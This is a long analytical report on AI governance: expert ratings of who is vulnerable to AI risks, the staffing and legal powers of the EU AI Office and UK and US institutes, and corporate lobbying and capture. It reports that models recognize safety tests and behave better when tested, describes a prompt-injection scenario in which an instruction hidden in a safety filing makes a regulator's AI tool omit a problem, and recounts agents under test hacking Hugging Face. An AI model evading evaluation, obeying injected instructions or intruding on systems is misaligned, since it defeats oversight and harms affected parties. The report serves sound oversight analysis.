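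This reasoning makes sense for job losses but doesn't apply to every risk. A company that profits from automation can still have its model stolen. The developers that profit are also mainly those that are already big. Another expert expects the largest companies to use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze newer laboratories, some of which might have to close or sell themselves cheaply, with losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Someone from an AI startup recalls having trouble renting processors because cloud providers preferred their existing corporate clients.

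In the same list, the expert rates national and regional governments "medium" because job losses affect them indirectly, through higher social spending, a shrinking tax base and political instability. The expert rates public sector administration "high" because tight budgets and hiring freezes could turn into job cuts for junior staff and closer surveillance of those who remain. A regulator belongs in both entries, since it is funded by taxes and employs junior staff whose work AI can do.

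Indirect harm is a poor reason for a low rating, because the study's definition explicitly includes it. The expert would need to show that the harm to governments is smaller, or that they can recover from it more easily. That may be true of a rich state that can borrow for years. Another panel member thought governments could face falling tax receipts, "huge deficits" and civil unrest while policymakers were unable to act. Neither expert estimates how much revenue a government might lose.

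### Does failing at the job count as harm?

Experts disagree most sharply about whether governing bodies can be harmed by their own failures. One expert writes that governance actors "aren't vulnerable to governance failures, they are responsible for it", arguing that if governance fails, they have probably just done their jobs badly without suffering direct harm. But the expert who rates them highly vulnerable to competitive dynamics counts a shift in an institute's priorities as damage, even if the institute keeps all its staff and money.

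Suppose a government fears losing the AI race and tells the imagined regulator to stop inspecting models and start promoting domestic companies. All 80 employees keep their jobs, the budget stays the same, and nobody steals anything. Two experts who agree on all these facts might still rate the regulator differently. One who counts only harm to people, money and property might rate it 2 (minimally vulnerable), while one who also counts the loss of its function as a regulator might rate it 4 (highly vulnerable).

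The choice between these readings matters more for some events than for others. The ratings here are only illustrations:

| What happens to the regulator | If only people, money and property count | If losing its function counts too |
|---|---|---|
| The government orders it to promote companies and stop inspections | 2 | 4 |
| A false test report leads it to approve an unsafe model | 2 | 4 |
| Thieves publish its files and its employees' home addresses | 4 | 4 |
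| Parliament halves its budget because tax income has collapsed | 4 | 5 |

The study's definitions support the broader reading, since they include indirect harm and a regulator's operations, such as inspections. The narrower reading also has odd results. For example, a judge who takes a bribe gets richer, but most people would say the court has suffered.

Being responsible for a problem doesn't protect anyone from it. MIT's *Delphi findings*, an online guide to the charts, separates vulnerability from responsibility, but several experts confused the two. One argued that developers who created a conscious AI would be "vulnerable" to the resulting responsibility, which is the opposite mistake from treating responsibility as protection. The expert who listed the victims of unemployment began by asking colleagues to rate the harm each group suffers, not the harm it causes.

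The sceptic would do better to argue that the rating for governance failure contains no information. Governance failure is itself a loss of function, so on the broader reading every regulator is extremely vulnerable to it by definition, however well run. The rating for competitive dynamics doesn't have this problem, because the pressure comes from outside the regulator, which may or may not withstand it.

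It is probably most useful to count lost function as harm when rating competitive dynamics, but to count only what happens to the regulator afterwards when rating governance failure. The regulator might lose its legal powers, budget or experienced staff. It might lose everything if a minister can abolish it, but little if the law protects its independence. The two experts then don't necessarily disagree, because they were rating different risks. The comments are anonymous, so the same person could have written both.

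Another panel member argues that governance actors are "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, just as judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them. In this expert's view, a regulator's job is to hold the right company to account. The expert asks who would otherwise hold the regulator to account, but in practice parliaments, courts and voters do. Someone who accepted both this argument and the sceptic's would give a failing regulator low ratings for responsibility and vulnerability, so its failure would hardly appear in the results.

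### Can someone be harmed without being exposed?

A similar dispute concerns attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a model into revealing private data. One expert disagreed with the median rating of AI users as "highly vulnerable". The expert argues that users are sensitive to these attacks because they suffer the consequences, but that they aren't exposed "in the relevant sense". Developers and deployers are exposed because attackers target the systems they build and run.

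By exposure, this expert means the place where the attacker gets in, which is narrower than the study's definition. Under that definition, anyone whose people or work interact with AI is exposed, including every user.

A difference in exposure alone can move a rating from 4 to 2. The study has no formula for combining exposure and sensitivity, but one common-sense method is to multiply them and take the square root, so that an actor with very little exposure can't get a high score. Suppose users have a sensitivity of 4. If their exposure is also 4, because they work with AI every day, their rating is √(4 × 4) = 4. If their exposure is 1, because attackers get in elsewhere, their rating is √(1 × 4) = 2. An expert who took the ordinary average would get 2.5 in the second case, so experts who agree on both exposure and sensitivity can still give different ratings.

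MIT's website makes the confusion more likely. Its guide to the charts describes each cell as showing how "exposed or vulnerable" an actor is, as if the two words meant the same thing.

The narrow meaning is useful for deciding who should fix the problem. If attackers get in through the supplier, a user can do little, and money spent on the supplier's defences protects many users at once. The study's broader meaning works better for deciding who needs a backup plan, because an agency that depends on a hacked tool has to keep working whoever was at fault.

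For a regulator, the distinction is also less clear than the expert suggests. According to another comment on the same risk, AI models process all instructions in the same way, whether they come from the system's administrator or from a user. Developers can add outside safeguards, but these sometimes fail. A company could therefore hide an instruction in a safety filing that the imagined regulator is legally obliged to accept, and the regulator's tool might follow it and leave a serious problem out of the summary.

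## Which public bodies and evaluators lack the staff, access and time to judge advanced AI?

Several experts in the Delphi study worried about AI systems that nobody can properly check. The bodies responsible for checking them all lack something they need to do so, but what they lack differs a good deal from one body to another.

| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | What it lacks most |
|---|---|---|
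| EU AI Office | Yes | Specialists |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Legal power |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Legal power and a stable mandate |
| European standards bodies | No | Time |
| AI regulator in a small or poor country | Only if national law allows it | Staff, money and bargaining power |
| Outside evaluators | No | Access that doesn't depend on the company |

### How information asymmetry weakens a regulator

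A regulator doesn't have the developer's model, the logs of what the model did, or the specialists who built it. It has to ask the developer for information, and it can only ask about things it already suspects. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators who fall behind the technology lose the ability to ask critical questions.

The company then decides what to send, and it can mislead the regulator without lying, either by overwhelming it with complicated material or by sending only the evidence that suits the company. Von Knebel calls both information capture.

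Suppose a developer has run 40 safety tests on a model, four of which went badly, and sends ten results to the imagined regulator of 80 people. If the company picks ten good results, everything in the file is true, but the regulator learns nothing about the problem. If the regulator draws ten at random from a full list, it has a 70% chance of seeing at least one bad result. The right to see the list and choose from it helps the regulator more reliably than a bigger file, because the company could send 36 results and still leave out all four failures.

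Someone at the agency then has to understand the results. An understaffed regulator will probably ask the company to explain them. Von Knebel finds that such regulators come to depend on the firms they supervise for information and even staff.

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office normally begins enforcement by requesting information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can then evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if its scientific advisers raise an alert. But officials may not notice that a plausible answer leaves something out, in which case they may never evaluate the model.

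Full disclosure would solve some of these problems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the owner had to reveal it. Frontier models are harder to assess because some of them recognize safety tests and change their behaviour. In research that Rost cites, models recognized these tests with nearly 80% accuracy.

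Misbehaviour can be much harder to detect in a model that recognizes when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary runs and can't recognize tests, an inspector who runs 30 tests has only a 4% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 2% of test runs on average, and the chance of 30 clean runs rises to 55%. Real models may be less consistent, since recognizing a test doesn't always lead a model to hide something. Giving the inspector every document wouldn't remove this problem.

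### The EU AI Office has powers but few specialists

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any body in the table. It can request access to a model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Company insiders can send the Office information through a whistleblower tool, so it doesn't depend only on what managers choose to share.

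These powers have gaps. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before release, which made it unclear whether the Office could act on OpenAI's July incident. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

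The Office also can't overrule another government. US export control orders made the EU wait months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An EU official admitted this could happen again.

Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. The difference may reflect new arrivals.

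Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the compliance unit together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, for a total of about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200. His figure is a political demand rather than a measure of workload, but the Office would be far short of it even if it filled every post.

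Pay is one reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found recent job postings at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Office can't realistically match that, because its funding of €46.5 million (about $55 million) would cover only 55 engineers at $1 million each, with nothing left for computers.

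The Office also has staffing problems that the EU could fix without paying million-dollar salaries. It can employ only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities, and takes months to hire, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

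The Office has started to use its powers despite the shortage. It has questioned leading developers about safety and written to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. A small staff can send 30 letters fairly easily, but checking the replies takes much longer. The signatories of an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

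### The British and American institutes have to ask nicely

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to hire than the AI Office. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical, and its initial funding was £100 million, over twice the AI Office's. It pays more than normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Transformer reported that the institute's senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join, and that at least two people moved there from the AI Office in 2025.

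Yet the institute can't make a developer hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Companies have given it early access to some models, but Rost points out that they can stop at any time. If a company stopped, no rule would require anyone to tell Parliament. A minister created the institute without legislation, so another minister could change its task or close it fairly easily.

The British institute needs developers to invite it to test their next models, so it has a reason to be tactful about earlier ones. A regulator with a right of entry would not have this incentive. There is no direct evidence that the institute has softened a finding to keep its access, and it has published results that are unflattering to developers, including findings that models can do cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience.

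The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models by agreement with their developers. It is less secure than the British institute because political leaders have already redirected it. Rost reports that the United States has also withdrawn from joint testing with other countries' institutes. The wider US government has more power, and its export controls held back Mythos, but the centre does not control them. The officials who can restrict a model work in a different part of government from those who test it, and they may act without the test results or ignore them.

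### Late standards and missing regulators

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC lack time, because their committees have to agree on how an engineer should check for things like "fairness" and "human oversight". Rost reports repeated delays, with final deadlines now in late 2027. The two bodies have no power over developers and don't need to inspect their models.

A late standard weakens other bodies too. Without a standard, a national inspector who knows that a system needs human oversight has to decide alone whether one employee with a stop button is enough. Companies face the same uncertainty, which gives them a reasonable argument for postponing the rules. The AI Omnibus, an EU law adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission avoided some of this delay with a separate code of practice. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies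 had signed it, though Meta refused.

The committees also make value judgements that look technical, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. Engineers from large companies can spare the time to attend more easily than patients or job applicants can. Rost is concerned that the democratic authority of the law doesn't extend to this work. Consulting more people would help but could delay the standards further.

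Many national authorities weren't ready either. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 EU countries had named both authorities the AI Act requires, and that 14 had named none by the relevant deadline. EU countries are mostly rich, and they had agreed to the law.

Regulators in poorer countries have the same difficulties and less money. One popular way for regulators to learn about new technology is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with relaxed rules. Von Knebel estimates that a single sandbox programme often costs six figures or more and requires staff who can work with each company separately.

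Osiptel, Peru's telecoms regulator, publishes a table of the comments it received on a proposed rule and explains why it accepted or rejected them. This makes it easier to see whether companies shaped a decision. If Peru put a similar regulator in charge of AI, the same practice would cost little, but it wouldn't give anyone access to the internals of a model made in California.

Small markets also have less bargaining power. Suppose a country copies the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, and a developer earns 0.2% of its turnover there. The fine would equal 15 years of local sales, so the developer would rather leave than pay. If it earned 20% of its turnover there, it would probably pay and stay. A small country can pass the same law as the EU and get much less from it, unless it acts together with others. It could also rely on tests by better-equipped countries, but it would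 then depend on their priorities and willingness to share results.

### What an outside evaluator could see at OpenAI

Outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, which tests advanced AI, have some of the best specialists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't examine.

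They had considerable access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. The agreed scope excluded several questions that a regulator would want answered:

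- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the intrusion had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

OpenAI chose which dates the work covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report except the work's general scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

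The data an investigator receives affects what it can find. METR's first dataset contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to find the agents involved, but it revealed little about what other agents were doing. After METR pointed out the limitation, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. METR could then check for missing material by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts that had produced them. It concluded that its dataset covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

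The three investigators also had far more to read than they could get through in the 18 working days they had between them. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

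They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI readers overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out.

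METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A hundred investigations on this scale would cost $40 million in computing alone, nearly three quarters of the AI Office's funding in the 2025 comparison. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Government testers that rely on voluntary access face the same pressure to be tactful.

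A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI invited outsiders early and widened their access when they asked. METR itself wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

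One good reason for developers to hesitate to give evaluators wider access is that evaluators can be hacked too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year, including the theft of a key to its account for public AI models. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. An evaluator with wider access would have more worth stealing and need to spend more on security.

### What can change before an audit starts

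Even a well-staffed body can be too slow. Illinois signed its frontier AI law in July 2026, but the audits it requires start in 2028, about 18 months later. One common measure of AI progress is the longest task a system can complete in half its attempts, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. Estimates of how quickly this length doubles range from about four to about seven months. If that pace continued, it would grow roughly 6- to 23-fold in 18 months.

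| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | A system that starts with one-day tasks could do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2^4.5, about 23-fold | Tasks of four to five working weeks |
| 7 months | 2^2.6, about 6-fold | Tasks of about six working days |

The two AI Office units are due to grow from 71 people to about 111 by the end of 2027, a 1.6-fold increase. Tasks that are 23 times as long don't require 23 times as many inspectors, but if inspectors' work grows even partly in line with task length, ordinary hiring can do little to keep up.

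Task length is only a rough guide to how hard a system is to regulate. A month of programming that ends in a working product may be easy to check, but a five-minute conversation in which a system persuades someone to make a bad investment is hard even to notice. The measure also doesn't account for how many people use the system, what it has permission to do, or whether it behaves differently when tested. People wouldn't necessarily trust a system that succeeds half the time to do the job. The trend could also slow before 2028.

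Some rules stay useful longer than others as AI advances. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan however capable the model has become, but the plan may no longer cover the right dangers. A plan written for a system that answers questions wouldn't cover much of what could go wrong with hundreds of agents that exchange messages with each other. An 18-month delay would weaken a law that requires companies to update their plans before each major release less than one that lists particular tests.

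### A comparison by six questions

Rost's comparison helps to separate problems caused by clever AI from those caused by weak institutions. He asks the same six questions about six arrangements:

- Legitimacy: does the body justify its decisions publicly, in terms the people affected could accept?
- Accountability: can an independent forum get information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
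- Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Non-domination: can the people affected effectively challenge decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does each decision belong to the level of government that can handle it?
- Resilience: does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails?

The possible answers are strong, adequate, strained and failing. Five of the six arrangements already govern AI. The sixth, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspects nuclear sites and is a popular model for an international AI inspectorate.

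| Question | US sentencing software | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
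| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Leaving out the IAEA, the arrangements run from the simplest AI on the left to the most advanced on the right, and their counts of strained or failing answers are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. These counts are at most weak evidence that oversight gets harder as AI gets more capable, because the first four hardly form a trend and the last column combines the most advanced AI with the weakest rules. Rost accepts that he can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker rules with this sample.

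All 36 ratings are also Rost's judgement alone, and he designed the questions. He explains his reasons for each rating and wants other analysts to repeat the exercise, but until they do, nobody knows how often a second rater would disagree.

At least one of Rost's ratings seems wrong by his own test. The corrigibility question is about *external* power to correct an AI system. Voluntary commitments give outsiders no such power, yet Rost rates them "strained", a better rating than the British institute's "failing", because developers can correct their own models. He concedes that another reviewer might choose "failing", which would be more consistent. He also rated the EU before its AI Office could enforce anything, so its accountability rating may now be too low.

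The comparison with nuclear inspection is more convincing than the counts. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb. There is no equivalent for a model's abilities, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

### Can powers, hiring and AI tools narrow the gap?

Regulators have long supervised industries that knew more than they did, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best evidence that strong powers help. It had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, and Rost found only one of the six areas strained. The FDA can order recalls and require changes to products already on the market. A regulator can take a device off sale without understanding every part of it, but it has to know when to do so. The FDA can also require evidence before a product reaches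 patients.

The FDA's record suggests that strong regulatory powers can make up for a moderate gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would be enough for frontier models. Most AI devices the FDA reviews do one narrow job, such as reading one type of scan, and none that it had authorized used generative AI. Job cuts of about 15% have also left it with fewer people to review a growing number of products.

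The evidence from the AI Office is weaker. The Commission says its rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but it declined to give details. If that is true, the office's powers achieve something the British institute can't, even with few staff to use them.

Britain's experience shows that governments can hire specialists when they pay more and relax recruitment rules. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the EU appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. The Office has since filled its long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler. The panel's members can help with a difficult evaluation, but they serve two-year terms and can't replace permanent staff who read filings every week. Von Knebel warns that borrowing expertise can make a regulator more dependent unless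 it learns from the experts and keeps that knowledge when they leave.

METR thinks it could not have done its investigation in the time available without AI tools, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. So the tools help most with finding material in a huge archive, provided that people check the important findings. An agency could reduce the risk of errors by comparing answers from two developers' models, although the models might share blind spots.

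Legal powers, staff and tools also work better together, because a body with the right to inspect a model still needs people who can examine it, and those people need access. On this view, the EU broadly has the legal powers that Britain needs, and Britain has the kind of skilled staff that the EU needs. The EU could copy Britain's hiring rules quite quickly, but Britain would need Parliament to pass a law granting the powers.

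The FDA also has a method that could make reviews faster. It can approve in advance a defined set of changes to a device that will keep developing, and the company needs a new review only if it goes beyond them. Rost suggests doing the same for frontier models, with agreed limits on their abilities and a compulsory outside review whenever a model exceeds one. Inspectors could then concentrate on the changes that matter most. But a model that can recognize the tests for those limits could exceed a limit without anyone noticing.

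## How can AI companies and the race for AI weaken regulators?

A regulator with plenty of staff and access can still fail if companies persuade the politicians who oversee it to weaken it, or if its government decides that rules would make the country lose its lead in AI. Companies' attempts to influence AI rules are easy to show because many leave a record, but it is much harder to show that the public got worse rules as a result.

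### When lobbying becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. George Stigler, the economist who formalized the theory, thought this was the norm, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He had in mind established companies that welcome strict rules, such as licences, because such rules keep newcomers out. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which companies get rules weakened or dropped.

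*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A bad policy that officials came up with on their own isn't capture, and neither is heavy lobbying that fails or leads to a good policy.

Suppose a developer persuades the imagined regulator of 80 people to cut safety filings from 200 pages to 50, reducing the time needed to read them all from 8,000 hours a year to 2,000. The change benefits everyone if the missing pages were padding, but it is regulatory capture if they contained the failed safety tests. The meeting and the arguments could be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from a record of the meeting whether the regulator had been captured.

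People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation and community empowerment. Someone who puts innovation first could see the shorter filings as good policy even if they left out a few test results.

### What experts described in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One interviewee worked in Congress and another had previously worked there. None of the people they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

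| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would lose America the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research on AI |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be seen with a famous chief executive |
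| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stalling a standards committee |
| Information overload | 1 | Flooding an agency with comments |

Agenda-setting is hard to counter because it happens before anyone has drafted a rule. Companies can set the agenda by moving the discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than any politician. Companies can also offer a ready-made solution. Some experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the model for regulation, and in 2026 members of both US parties supported bills that would require developers to write such policies. Whether this influence amounts to capture depends on how good the policies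 are.

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed how companies might use regulation against competitors. Most also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The table shows how often experts named each channel when they had a list in front of them, not how well the channel works. The sample is also small, at seventeen interviews, and non-random, because the researchers found interviewees through directories, searches and referrals.

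Some of the experts' answers from early 2024 are now out of date. Few considered donations important, but AI groups have since become some of the biggest single-issue spenders in American elections. None thought companies were trying to change the structure of the bodies that govern AI, and the US government rewrote its safety institute's mission the following year. There was also hardly any enforcement for companies to resist at the time. Now that the EU's AI Office can fine developers, they have more to gain from responding to it slowly and from hiring its staff. One expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry.

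Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Two experts independently brought up his case.

### A count of 249 instances

Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of corporate influence and found 249 instances. Their study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), sorts the mechanisms into five categories.

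Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The team sampled these from 24,629 Google News results, after keeping only Reuters reports and filtering the headlines for relevance.

Two team members labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and chose none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped a label if one of them still found the evidence too weak. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but they agreed so little at first that another team could easily have reached a different total.

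All but 11 of the articles contained at least one mechanism. The most common were attempts to shape public discussion and to get around existing law, such as copyright or privacy law. The team also found arguments justifying the companies' position in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

The results depended heavily on how the researchers found the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because the first depends on what interests researchers who study capture and the second on what Reuters considers news, which rarely includes a routine meeting with an official.

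In the study, twelve articles contained the argument that competitiveness matters more than oversight, and in eight of those the team also recorded a government that had adopted the industry's framing. This fits the idea that the AI race gives companies an argument that ministers will repeat. But ministers may worry about foreign competition without being lobbied, and an article can't show who convinced whom.

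Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't show whether any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. Suppose companies in one country hold 50 meetings with ministers and the law passes unchanged, while companies in another stop the bill with one phone call. A count would record 50 instances in the first country and one in the second, though only the second might have suffered capture. Under Wei and colleagues' two conditions, most of the 249 instances are at best evidence of attempted capture. Some, such as exaggerating what a product can do, need not involve a regulator.

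The paper concludes that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be right, but its count supports only the more modest claim that news about AI regulation often describes companies trying to escape or shape it.

### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for a total of 324 lobbyists (Issue One, *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*), or about three for every five members of Congress.

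Spending rose again in the third quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes these figures from the companies' own filings:

- Nvidia, $2.15 million
- Anthropic, $2.11 million
- OpenAI, $1.53 million

Each sum was a record for the company that spent it. Together they add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae explains that Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two companies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company.

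These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Nvidia's topics included 6G networks and export controls, and OpenAI's included copyright. Only part of the money was spent on lobbying about safety rules, and the filings don't show how much.

AI companies and their investors spent far more on the midterm elections of November 2026. Most of it went through super PACs, American campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the two main networks:

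| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The candidates it spent more on had mixed results. It spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state.

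The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups on the other side spent about $15 million for him, but he lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Since the side that spent more lost, money alone evidently doesn't decide such a race.

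Election spending could weaken regulation even if it changes few results. A state legislator considering writing an AI bill now knows that it may attract $8 million in hostile advertising. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Other legislators could be deterred by the advertising or encouraged by these wins.

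The money on both sides comes largely from the technology industry, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Yet in a CNBC survey cited by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, a bigger step than stricter oversight. Legislators can hear a well-funded argument between two parts of the industry but little from people who belong to neither.

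### How the US AI Safety Institute got a new mission

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, within a Commerce Department agency. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The department announced that the center would keep part of the old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center would also take on work more related to competition, by assessing the AI systems of America's rivals and helping protect American technology from foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

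The second job could set the center against the EU's AI Office, though both examine the same companies' models. An accurate test result that reflects badly on an American developer could also help a foreign regulator justify a restriction. Wei and colleagues list such double mandates as a possible result of capture, because an agency with two goals may achieve only one.

The new mission shows that competition between countries was at least part of the government's reasoning, but not that the race caused the change. A new administration that disliked its predecessor's policy could have found another justification. There is even less evidence of capture by companies. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organizations that asked Congress to give the institute a permanent basis in law. Congress had not done so, which made it easy for a minister to change the institute's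 name and purpose.

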